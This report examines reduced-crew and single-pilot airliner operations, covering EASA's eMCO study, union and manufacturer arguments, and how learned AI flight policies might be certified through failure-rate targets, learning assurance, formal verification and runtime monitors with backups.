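The project covered two concepts. In extended minimum-crew operations (eMCO), two pilots are aboard, but one sleeps for part of the cruise while the other flies alone. In single-pilot operations (SiPO), one pilot flies the whole trip. The final report deals with eMCO. European rules now require two pilots on every airline jet and on any airliner with more than nine passenger seats.

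One pilot already flies alone at times under a practice called controlled rest, in which the other may nap in the seat for up to 45 minutes and then has 20 minutes to wake up properly. An eMCO period would last longer, around two to two and a half hours, and the sleeping pilot would probably be outside the cockpit. The autopilot would have to be working, and the crew could not start the period if they expected bad weather. If a serious problem came up, the pilot flying would wake the other.

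The researchers reviewed earlier work, interviewed manufacturers, surveyed European pilots and ran two simulator experiments. One, in an Airbus A320 simulator, looked at sleepiness and boredom. The other, in an A350 simulator, covered normal flying and failures. They then went through the events that can occur on a flight, from a radio call to a fire, and asked what would change if only one pilot were awake.

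In an older simulation study, a second pilot took 90 seconds on average to notice that a colleague was subtly incapacitated, and times ranged from 30 seconds to four minutes. Rutten and colleagues found no instrument that could match a person at noticing this. Eye trackers may fail behind sunglasses, and software that looks for illogical inputs has nothing to examine in cruise, when a pilot may not touch anything for a long time. A cabin crew member could look in every 15 minutes, but a pilot who collapsed at a random moment would then wait 7.5 minutes on average to be found, and cargo flights have no cabin crew. Sudden, complete incapacitation is very rare. Rutten and colleagues put the risk at about one in a million for older pilots but don't say whether that is per flight or per hour.

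In the sleep experiment, 80% of the crews reported high fatigue during the one-pilot period. The pilots flying were bored, and several thought they had briefly fallen asleep. Waking the other pilot doesn't immediately restore a full crew, because earlier research suggests that grogginess after sleep can last up to 35 minutes. The experiment found no effect of grogginess on performance, and crews coming out of the one-pilot period handled an engine fire as well as crews who had stayed together. But few pilots took part, and the sleeper was already awake and back in the cockpit when the fire began.

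If the cabin loses pressure at 35,000 feet, a person may have as little as 15 seconds of useful consciousness. In that time, a sleeping pilot would have to wake up, understand what was happening and put on a mask.

In normal cruise, pilots flying alone rated their workload as comfortable or lower. Workload could become high during a complex failure, though it varied a lot between crews. Pilots who called their colleague back early, when a passenger's illness was only starting to worsen, had an easier time than those who waited.

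One pilot, alone during a medical emergency, chose the wrong airport to divert to. The mistake was corrected only after the other pilot came back and they worked through the decision together. This single case doesn't give an error rate, but a second pilot is there to catch this kind of mistake. Rutten and colleagues think software could check some predictable tasks, but they found no technical or procedural solution that replaces a colleague's check in general.

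They also note that a pilot flying alone can't leave the seat to use the toilet, and healthy pilots go a little over two hours between visits.

Rutten and colleagues conclude that a level of safety equal to two-pilot flying "can currently not be demonstrated", which is a weaker finding than that eMCO is more dangerous. The manufacturers gave no details of the systems meant to support the lone pilot, so the researchers couldn't assess how well those systems would work. A manufacturer can fairly point out that the study therefore never tested its future cockpit. A company that wants permission to remove a safeguard has to let the replacement be assessed and show that it works.

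### What EASA did next

EASA accepted the conclusion and changed its plans. According to its account of the project as of June 2026, rulemaking will concentrate on advanced cockpit technology for two-pilot crews. EASA has in mind a "Smart Cockpit" that reduces workload and monitors whether pilots are alert. If that technology proves useful in normal two-pilot flying, it may later be the basis for new kinds of operation.

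In effect, EASA has decided to measure the benefit of adding the software before anyone removes a pilot. It hasn't permanently rejected reduced crews. AFM.aero's *European Regulator Halts Single-Pilot Certification Efforts Amid Safety and Technology Concerns* (2025) calls the decision a temporary pause and expects Airbus to continue its research. The article says the pause followed strong opposition from unions, whereas EASA cites the study's findings, and both may have contributed.

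Ryan (2026), in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, reports that EASA is moving towards AI requirements for specific areas of use and that companies showed cockpit systems at an event in Cologne.

### The case for fewer pilots

Airliners once needed five people in the cockpit, including a navigator, a radio operator and a flight engineer. In *System architecture for single-pilot aircraft in commercial air transport operations*, Asokan notes that crews shrank to two over several decades and expects the trend to continue. Flying became much safer over the same period, though better engines, training and collision warnings explain much of that improvement. The history shows that a crew can shrink without a rise in accidents, but it doesn't prove that smaller crews are safer.

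Manufacturers and airlines have seriously considered flying airliners with one pilot. Forbes BiH's *Da li će putnički avioni sa jednim pilotom postati stvarnost* reports that Airbus and Dassault asked EASA to look into it. Airbus also worked with Cathay Pacific on Project Connect, which aimed to have one pilot in the cockpit for most of a long-haul flight by 2025. Lufthansa ran trials but had no plans to adopt the practice. *Single-pilot airline operations*, a scholarly paper, says most major aircraft manufacturers are working on single-pilot aircraft.

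The motives for replacing one pilot are mostly practical. Pilots are expensive to train and pay, and there may not be enough of them. An FAA working group recorded worries about an imminent shortage as early as 2013. Cruise is quiet, so paying two people to monitor it looks wasteful. In *Concept of Operations for RCO/SPO*, Matessa, Strybel and colleagues argue that a well-designed system could cut costs while keeping flying safe. Their group includes a developer at the avionics company Rockwell Collins.

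Software also doesn't get bored after two hours, and it performs a routine task in much the same way every time. Embraer's automatic takeoff system gains its extra range from this consistency, which is a reason to automate the task. But the system flies with two pilots aboard, so consistency alone isn't a reason to remove one.

The savings from eMCO are uncertain. Long flights often carry extra pilots so that everyone can rest, and eMCO could make some of them unnecessary. Rutten and colleagues found that this would bring an economic benefit only if regulators also allowed longer duty periods. They saw no sign of such a change, so they expected equipment and training costs without the savings. The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots' unions, says eMCO aims to extend maximum flight times by giving pilots more rest in the air. Most of the financial case depends on relaxing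 these limits, which would make fatigue among pilots flying alone a bigger concern.

### The case for two pilots

The unions' best argument is that a second pilot can respond to problems nobody predicted. A designer has to decide in advance what the software will check, while a second pilot can notice slurred speech, an odd choice of airport or a smell of burning. The FAA's working group lists real emergencies in which crews had to rely on their own knowledge and experience because no checklist existed, or because several failures required several checklists at once. Two pilots can also disagree and talk it through, as the crew in the European experiment did about the diversion.

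ALPA, the pilots' union, cites a paper's warning that the incapacitation of a lone pilot could be catastrophic. In a crew of two, either pilot can take over from the other without any new technology. ALPA also says in *A Gamble with Safety* (2024) that working in pairs improves learning. First officers now learn the job beside captains, and an airline that flew with one pilot would need another way to give them that experience.

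AVweb's *EASA Pulls Back On Single-Pilot Ops* describes unions as concerned about both safety and job security. Their interest in protecting jobs is a reason to check their numbers, such as the 157,000, but it doesn't make their argument wrong. Manufacturers also have an interest, since they have products to sell. The European project is useful because its researchers represent neither group, and their findings support the unions' main concerns. The international pilots' federation called the study a validation but not a final verdict, according to Aviationline's *Single-pilot concept stalls on safety grounds for now*, and that is a fair reading.

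For about 40 years, the FAA granted exemptions that let one pilot fly certain Cessna Citation business jets certified for two. *FAA Ends Single-pilot Exemptions for Several Cessna Aircraft* (Htin, 2026) reports that the agency withdrew the exemption with effect from 29 September 2026. The change affected roughly 1,250 aircraft, according to *FAA Rescinds Single-Pilot Exemption for Cessna Citation 500* (Comoglio, 2026). The German report *FAA verwirft Sonderregelung für Citation-Jets* (2026) cites fatal accidents and widespread breaches of the exemption's conditions as background.

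These jets had no AI copilot, and private owners fly under less supervision than airline crews, so their accidents are weak evidence of how safe an airliner with an AI copilot would be. The breaches are more relevant, because reduced-crew flying depends on pilots keeping to conditions, such as leaving a groggy colleague out of decisions for a fixed time. Most participants in the European experiments found that rule hard to follow.

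Opinion among specialists seems to be shifting. Dubois writes in *New Research and Technologies Fuel Single-Pilot Operations Debate* that smaller crews long seemed inevitable, but that support for keeping two people in the cockpit is growing.

### Military crews

Armed forces have their own reasons for wanting smaller crews. Matessa and colleagues include military flying in their definition of reduced-crew operations. DARPA's ALIAS and Merlin's system for large cargo aircraft are both intended partly to reduce crew size.

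On a military mission where the aircraft may be shot down, flying with one pilot instead of two puts one fewer person in danger, and there are usually no paying passengers. A commander might reasonably accept a higher chance of an accident in exchange. The same decision would be hard to defend on a scheduled flight with 300 people aboard, so military approval of one-pilot crews would be weak evidence about whether airlines should use them. Military flying could still produce useful data if the services published how often lone pilots made errors that a colleague would have caught.

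### From assistance to replacement

An assistant for two pilots could well become an argument for having only one. The unions expect this, and ECA regards one pilot in the cruise as the step before one pilot for the whole flight. Some of the people developing the technology are thinking beyond one pilot. *Single Pilot Commercial Aircraft* (2021), from ATI, a British funder of aerospace research, quotes Thomas Edwards of NASA asking "is one pilot a logical stepping stone on the way to zero pilots?" EASA's plan also leaves the possibility open, since a Smart Cockpit that works well with two pilots may lead to new concepts.

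Ten years of accident-free flights with two pilots and an AI copilot would not show that the software can replace one of the pilots. The record would reflect the work of all three, and the second pilot may have been correcting the software's failures all along without anyone noticing. People might misread the record as evidence for removing a pilot, but it would be a mistake to oppose useful assistance for that reason.

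Airlines could separate the contributions by recording who caught each error. In this invented example, the software logs an error before it alerts anyone, so that neither checker influences the other. Over 100,000 flights, the software catches 450 of the flying pilots' errors and the second pilots catch 300, of which 250 are the same ones. Together they catch 500. If they work independently, the total number of errors is about:

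450 × 300 / 250 = 540

About 40 errors got past both the pilots and the software. Two pilots without the software would have let 240 through (540 − 300), and one pilot with it would have let 90 through (540 − 450). One pilot with the software would therefore catch more errors than today's crews, but would still let through more than twice as many as two pilots with the software.

The estimate of 40 is probably too low, because errors that both checkers tend to miss for the same reason are never logged. It also assumes that a pilot makes no more errors alone than with a colleague sharing the work. Two-pilot flights can't test that assumption or show what happens when a lone pilot falls ill. Data from these flights could therefore show that the software isn't ready to replace a pilot, but a good result would only justify testing it next in a simulator with one pilot.

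## How a learned flying system could be shown to be safe

The maker of an AI copilot has to convince a regulator that its dangerous failures will be rare enough, whether it assists two pilots or replaces one of them. The more harm a failure could do, the rarer it has to be. The worst failures of an airliner's systems have to be so rare that test flying can't confirm the rate, so the maker needs other kinds of evidence. Regulators are still working out what that evidence should be for a system that learned its behaviour from data.

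### One in a billion

The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance for makers of large aeroplanes, gives each class of failure a permitted average probability per flight hour.

| Class | Effect | Permitted probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margins or slightly more work for the crew | About 1 in 1,000 or less |
| Major | Much smaller margins or much more work for the crew, possibly injuries | About 1 in 100,000 or less |
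| Hazardous | A crew too overloaded to rely on, or serious or fatal injuries to a few people | About 1 in 10 million or less |
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | About 1 in a billion or less |

The International Federation of Airworthiness derives the last figure from a limit for the whole aircraft, whose systems together should cause less than one accident in 10 million hours. If a typical large aircraft has 100 failures that could each cause a fatal accident, each is allowed a hundredth of that rate, or one in a billion hours. The 100 is an assumed round number. The FAA accepts less demanding targets for small aeroplanes.

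According to the FAA, a design that meets the numerical target has "some, but not necessarily sufficient, evidence" of compliance. With narrow exceptions, no single failure may be catastrophic, and the maker must also consider design mistakes. So if one wrong output from a policy could crash the aircraft, something independent of the policy should be able to prevent the crash.

### Three billion hours

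Suppose a system fails at a steady rate of r times an hour. The chance of n independent hours without a failure is e^(−rn), the formula applied earlier to Joby's 40 hours around Hawaii. The highest rate that is still compatible with a clean record, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

r = ln(20) / n ≈ 3 / n

To show with 95% confidence that a system fails less than once in a billion flight hours, it would have to fly about three billion hours without a failure. A hundred aircraft flying day and night would need roughly 3,400 years. The world's jets make about 24 million departures a year, so if each flight lasts two and a half hours, the whole fleet would need about 50 years. A single failure would raise the requirement to 4.7 billion hours. If the software changed, the earlier hours might no longer count. A hundred flights over the same route in the same weather also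 provide much less information than a hundred flights over different routes in different weather.

Conventional equipment hasn't flown three billion hours before approval either. Its makers calculate a system's failure rate from the failure rates of its parts. If two independent computers each fail once in 100,000 hours, both will fail in the same hour about once in 10 billion hours, and 300,000 hours without a failure are enough to support the figure for each computer.

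That works for parts that wear out, but a programming error is present in both computers from the start. The FAA accepts that exhaustive testing of a complex system may be impossible and lets makers rely on development assurance instead. Makers write down what the system has to do, check that the requirements are complete, and verify that the design meets them, with more rigour where a failure would do more harm. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *What it will take to certify AI for commercial aviation* describes how developers must trace what the software does back to a documented requirement.

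Training breaks the trace from requirement to code. An engineer can point to the code that limits a conventional autopilot's descent near the ground, but in a learned policy the same behaviour comes from thousands of weights that nobody chose individually, and no single weight corresponds to the requirement.

### Why simulated hours don't fill the gap

A simulator could simulate three billion hours of flight in 125 days if it ran 1,000 times faster than real time on each of 1,000 computers. But a simulator contains only the situations its designers thought of, and it relies on their estimate of how the aircraft responds.

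Suppose that once in 10 million hours the real aircraft meets a situation missing from the simulator, and that the policy crashes in one of ten such cases. Real crashes would then occur once in 100 million hours, ten times the permitted rate. The simulator could still run for three billion hours without a crash, and running it for longer wouldn't reveal the problem because the situation never occurs in it.

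Simulation is more useful for a known danger whose frequency comes from real records. Suppose ice blocks the speed sensors once in 100,000 flight hours. To keep the resulting catastrophes to one in a billion hours, the policy may fail in at most one of 10,000 blockages. Running 30,000 varied simulated blockages without a failure would support that. The result depends on how accurately the simulator reproduces the blockage, which engineers can check against recorded incidents. The maker has to repeat the exercise for every other danger on the list.

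### Evidence about the data and the training

Regulators' main answer to the missing trace is learning assurance, which is documented evidence that the data, training and testing make a learned component fit for its stated use. For a policy copied from pilots, the work might go as follows.

The maker first defines the operating range, which engineers call the operational design domain. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) describes it as the set of conditions in which the learned part has to work as expected and the framework for choosing its data. The range for landing a light aircraft might include approach speeds of 60 to 80 knots, crosswinds up to 15 knots, a span of weights and a list of runway slopes. It should also include the permitted sensor faults.

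Then the maker has to show that the data covers this range. Six conditions divided into ten bands each give a million combinations. A thousand hours of flying, recorded at ten rows a second, gives 36 million rows, an average of 36 per combination. But most would come from ordinary approaches in light wind, and many combinations of strong crosswind, heavy load and high speed would have no data. The maker can record more flights in those conditions, show that the gap is harmless or shrink the operating range. Even data that covers every combination could be bad, since all the pilots might share a bad habit.

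Training records let someone else reconstruct how a policy was trained. They should show which flights the team discarded, how many rows it shifted the controls to allow for reaction time, which version of the data produced which policy, and the random starting weights. Neumark's ten policies differed only in those weights, and only two met his thresholds with all the sensor and elevator effects added, so a maker who trained ten policies and submitted the best should have to disclose that.

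The final test has to use data from flights that played no part in training. Holding out individual rows from the training flights isn't enough, because each row is nearly identical to its neighbour a tenth of a second away. The test also has to include having the policy fly. The *Aero-VPA* policy had a tiny error on expert flights it hadn't trained on, but failed all 60 of its missions.

After approval, the operator watches for conditions that drift away from the training data, such as a new type of sensor or a change in how pilots fly the approach. Methods for detecting unfamiliar input help, but they raise false alarms and miss some faults, as described earlier. If the maker retrains the policy on the new data, much of the testing has to start again.

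All this makes a bad policy less likely to reach an aircraft. It doesn't establish a failure rate of one in a billion, but conventional development assurance doesn't establish one for software either. However, aviation has decades of service experience with conventional methods and hardly any with learned flight controllers.

### Where the rules stand

Europe's framework is well advanced but not yet binding. EASA (2026) described it to a conference of aviation authorities in September. The framework sorts AI into levels by the human's role. Level 1 systems assist a person, Level 2 systems can decide or act under human oversight, and Level 3 systems may operate with little or no human intervention in real time. A copilot that advises would be Level 1, and one that flies under a pilot's supervision would probably be Level 2.

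EASA's guidance for the first two levels dates from March 2024. In June 2026 EASA (2026) released a proposed new issue that adds Level 3 and reinforcement learning, and took comments on it until 12 August. Separately from this guidance, EASA published its first proposed requirements on 10 November 2025, partly in response to the EU's AI Act. They cover systems that assist or cooperate with people, and EASA expects them to maintain the present level of safety. Ryan reports that comments on the requirements closed in March 2026, that EASA's replies were still pending in September, and that a second proposal will apply the general requirements to individual areas of aviation.

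The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024) distinguishes learned AI, which stays fixed after training, from learning AI, which continues to change in use. It favours introducing AI step by step, beginning with lower-risk uses, but sets no requirements that a maker could certify against. In 2026 the FAA and EASA agreed to align their approval pathways for advanced technologies and speed up the introduction of automated flight decks, according to AVweb's *FAA, EASA To Streamline Advanced Aviation Approvals* (2026).

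Industry and regulators are also writing a joint standard, called ARP6983 in the US and ED-324 in Europe. According to SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation of the seventh draft, the first issue covers only systems that use supervised learning, in which a system learns from examples with known answers, and that stop learning before use. It leaves out human factors and information security.

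Behavioural cloning is supervised learning, so a policy trained this way could qualify on the basis of its training method. Reinforcement learning will not be covered until a second issue. The aerobatic policy of Goktas Sever and colleagues would qualify except for its last training step, which added a correction trained by reinforcement learning.

The draft standard also doesn't cover learned parts that need a development level stricter than C, a limit that matters more for flight control than the first. Aviation's levels run from E, for functions whose failure has no effect on safety, to A, for those whose failure is catastrophic. Level C corresponds to a major failure. The draft therefore offers no way to certify a learned policy that could crash an airliner by itself.

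The schedule has also slipped. The first ballot drew about 1,800 comments, and in August 2025 the committee was aiming to publish in June 2026. The European working group's page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, still lists the standard as a draft, with a target date of 31 December 2026. A study of what reinforcement learning would require has a target date of June 2027.

### Proving what a small network will do

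For a small enough network, mathematics can settle what no number of test cases could. Many networks use units that output max(0, x), which is zero for a negative input and the input itself for a positive one. Here is an invented network with two units and one input x, the bank error in degrees:

u = 0.1 × max(0, x) − 0.05 × max(0, x − 5)

Suppose the stick command u must never exceed 1.5 for errors between 0 and 20 degrees. The formula is one straight line from 0 to 5 degrees and another from 5 to 20, and each line is highest at one of its ends. The outputs at 0, 5 and 20 degrees are 0, 0.5 and 1.25, so the command stays below 1.5 for every error in the range. Testing every whole degree would not prove this, because it would leave the values in between unchecked.

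Each unit can be on or off, so a network with 300 units has up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations, or about 2 followed by 90 zeros. A useful program has to rule out nearly all of them without checking each one.

The best-known example is ACAS Xu, a system that tells uncrewed aircraft which way to turn to avoid a collision. An early version used a table of more than 2 gigabytes, too large for many aircraft computers. Researchers trained 45 neural networks to reproduce the table, and together they take up less than 3 megabytes. Each network has 300 units, and its inputs are the distance between the two aircraft and their directions and speeds. It scores five possible pieces of advice (a weak or strong turn either way, or no turn), and the system issues the one with the lowest score. The software chooses which network to use based on the previous advice and the time until the aircraft are at similar heights.

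Katz, Barrett and colleagues, including Kochenderfer, checked these networks in *Reluplex* (2017). One requirement was that the score for not turning stay below a fixed limit if the other aircraft is far away and much slower. Their program proved this for 41 of the 45 networks and ran out of time on the other four. It also found a fault in one network. When the aircraft were far apart in height and the last advice had been a weak left turn, the network was supposed to continue that turn or cancel it, but it gave other advice for some inputs that random testing could easily have missed.

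The proofs apply only to requirements that somebody can write as a formula. "Don't turn towards a nearby aircraft" can become one, but nobody has a formula for flying an approach like a good captain. The proofs also assume the inputs are correct, so a false distance reading could still lead to a collision.

Most important, a proof about a single output doesn't show what happens after the aircraft moves. *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype Is Unsafe* (Bak and Tran, 2022) examined whole encounters and found some that ended in a collision, even assuming perfect sensors, an aircraft that followed advice instantly and another aircraft that flew straight. The networks were prototypes, so the result doesn't show that later versions of ACAS Xu are unsafe. But researchers had been proving properties of the same networks for years, and those properties weren't enough to guarantee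 that the aircraft would avoid collisions.

### Whether many small networks are easier to certify

The Intelligent Autopilot System looks well suited to proofs of this kind because its 22 networks are small. A network with one input and one output can be plotted on a sheet of paper, and when something goes wrong, engineers can find the network responsible and replace it. Both are advantages over one large network.

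Two networks that are each correct can still work badly together. Suppose the first reads the altitude error every ten seconds and requests the climb rate that would remove it in the next ten. The second delivers exactly that climb rate, but ten seconds late. Engineers could prove that the first always steers towards the target and that the second always meets its deadline.

Suppose the aircraft starts 100 feet low in level flight. Each new error is the last one minus the one before it, because the aircraft is still making the climb requested for the earlier error. At ten-second intervals, the errors are 100, 100, 0, −100, −100, 0 and 100. The aircraft keeps swinging between 100 feet above and 100 feet below its target indefinitely, even though both networks meet their requirements.

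Networks that each behave correctly can still be unsafe in combination. For example, after an engine loses power, the altitude network raises the nose within its proven limit, and the speed network correctly commands full throttle. The engine can't supply the power, and the aircraft stalls. A proof of safety would have to cover both networks and the aircraft's performance.

Dividing a policy into small networks moves some of the difficulty from the networks to the connections between them. Twenty-two networks form 231 pairs, not counting larger groups or the flight manager that switches the networks on and off. The FAA warns that failures with minor or major effects individually may be hazardous or catastrophic in combination, and it expects makers of integrated systems to look for such combinations. Dividing the policy probably still helps overall if the connections are few and documented,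 but certifying each of the 22 networks separately isn't enough to certify the whole system.

### A simple backup and the moment to switch

Another approach is to leave the policy unproven and limit the harm it can do. A runtime monitor tracks the flight and hands control to a simpler backup when the aircraft nears a limit. The maker then has to show that the monitor always switches in time and that the backup can recover the aircraft from any state in which it may take over. Engineers can build both parts by conventional methods.

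Adding a monitor and backup breaks the billion-hour target into smaller ones. Suppose the policy makes a dangerous error once in 10,000 hours, and the monitor and backup fail to correct one such error in 100,000. Together, these rates give one catastrophe in a billion hours. By the 3/n rule, 30,000 flight hours without a dangerous error would support the first rate, and 300,000 simulated takeovers without a failure would support the second, both of which are practical to test.

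The timing is harder to get right. Consider an airliner on approach whose backup starts a go-around, with the upward acceleration of 6.4 feet per second squared used in the earlier landing example. The monitor and backup take half a second to act. At a sink rate of v, the height they need is:

H = 0.5 × v + v² / (2 × 6.4)

At a sink rate of 25 feet per second, that is 61 feet, so an engineer might set the monitor to switch at 61 feet.

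That would be too late, because the policy still controls the aircraft during the half-second and may be pushing the nose down. If its commands increase the sink rate by 6.4 feet per second every second, the aircraft is sinking at 28.2 feet per second when the backup takes over. It has lost 13 feet by then and needs another 62 to level out, a total of 75 feet, so it hits the ground. The monitor therefore has to allow for the worst command the policy could give before the switch takes effect.

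Switching earlier can interrupt good landings. On a normal approach at 12 feet per second, the same worst-case calculation gives 25 feet. If the flare begins at 30 feet, the designer can add only five feet for gusts and sensor errors before this starts to happen.

The multiplication also fails if the policy and the monitor share a sensor. If one in 1,000 of the policy's dangerous errors comes from a false height reading that also causes the monitor to miss the error, catastrophes occur at least once in 10 million hours, which is 100 times the acceptable rate.

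A monitor can also break unnoticed, because it does nothing on most flights. For hidden failures like this, the FAA generally accepts a probability of up to 1 in 1,000 that the part is already broken. At that probability, the failure the part guards against may occur at most once in a million hours. The policy above errs 100 times as often, so the probability that its monitor is broken must be no more than 1 in 100,000. If monitors break once in 100,000 hours, the system must test its monitor about once an hour during flight.

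### Two safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use, with evidence for each claim. The table outlines two hypothetical examples, one for a copilot that suggests diversion airports and one for a copilot that flies the approach while a pilot supervises.

| Subject of the claim | Copilot that suggests airports | Copilot that flies the approach |
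|---|---|---|
| Normal use | Suggestions suit the aircraft, weather and runway throughout the operating range | Approaches stay within limits throughout the range, including after the policy's own errors |
| Unfamiliar conditions | The screen shows that no reliable suggestion is available | Control passes to the backup while recovery is still possible |
| Wrong output | The pilot can recognize and reject it in time | The monitor catches it and the backup recovers |
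| False data | The pilot can check the suggestion against another source | The monitor and backup don't depend on the false reading |
| Separation | The copilot can't move the controls or block other warnings | The pilot can always disconnect it, and no disconnection leaves the aircraft without a controller |
| Service records | The airline logs bad suggestions and whether pilots caught them | The airline logs every switch to the backup and every pilot takeover |

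Suppose crews ask for a diversion airport once in 1,000 flight hours. If pilots reliably catch bad suggestions, the extra work and lost time might amount to a major failure at worst. The target for such failures is at most one in 100,000 flight hours, so at most one suggestion in 100 may be bad. The maker could support that with 300 independent test requests that produce no bad suggestions. If pilots can't catch the mistake and it could crash the aircraft, at most one suggestion in a million may be bad, and the maker needs three million clean tests. Human review therefore reduces the testing by a factor of 10,000, but only if pilots reliably catch the errors.

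The claim that a pilot will catch a bad suggestion is believable for a diversion, because the pilot may have 20 minutes and can compare the runway length on a chart with the distance the aircraft needs. The maker should still test the claim in a simulator by planting bad suggestions among many good ones, with pilots who are busy and have come to trust the system.

The same copilot would need a different safety case if it also suggested flap settings for takeoff. A person was also reviewing the language model's wrong flap advice at Telluride, but a pilot who didn't check the handbook had little sign of the mistake until the aircraft failed to climb. EASA also warns that simply putting a human "in the loop" is not enough.

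The FAA lets a maker count on the crew's response only if the aircraft indicates the failure, the crew will recognize it, and they can reasonably be expected to act successfully in time. The agency doesn't currently consider it feasible to assign probabilities to crew errors. If specialists judge the indication recognizable and the workload acceptable, the analysis may treat the response as successful. This makes the judgement nearly all or nothing, although the takeover studies described earlier found wide variation between people. Following a 2020 instruction from Congress, the FAA's guidance also emphasizes clear documentation of pilot response times, which should make weak assumptions easier to spot.

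In the earlier example of the copilot that flies the approach, a fault made the aircraft sink at 25 feet per second, and levelling out took 49 feet. If the fault occurs at 200 feet, the pilot has (200 − 49) / 25, or about six seconds, to notice it, understand it and take control, which is about a second less than the example allowed. At 1,000 feet the pilot has 38 seconds, so the maker could reasonably count on the pilot to handle a sudden fault, though a gentle one might go unnoticed for most of that time.

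Below a certain height, then, the safety case has to rely on the monitor and backup even with an attentive pilot. The draft joint standard leads to the same design, because it allows learned parts only up to level C. Existing aviation guidelines can accept that level for one part of a critical system if an independent part, built to level A, can prevent the catastrophe. The learned policy could then fly the approach only in conditions from which the conventional backup could recover. For example, if the backup can land in crosswinds of only up to 25 knots, an airline would gain little from a policy that can land in a 50-knot crosswind.
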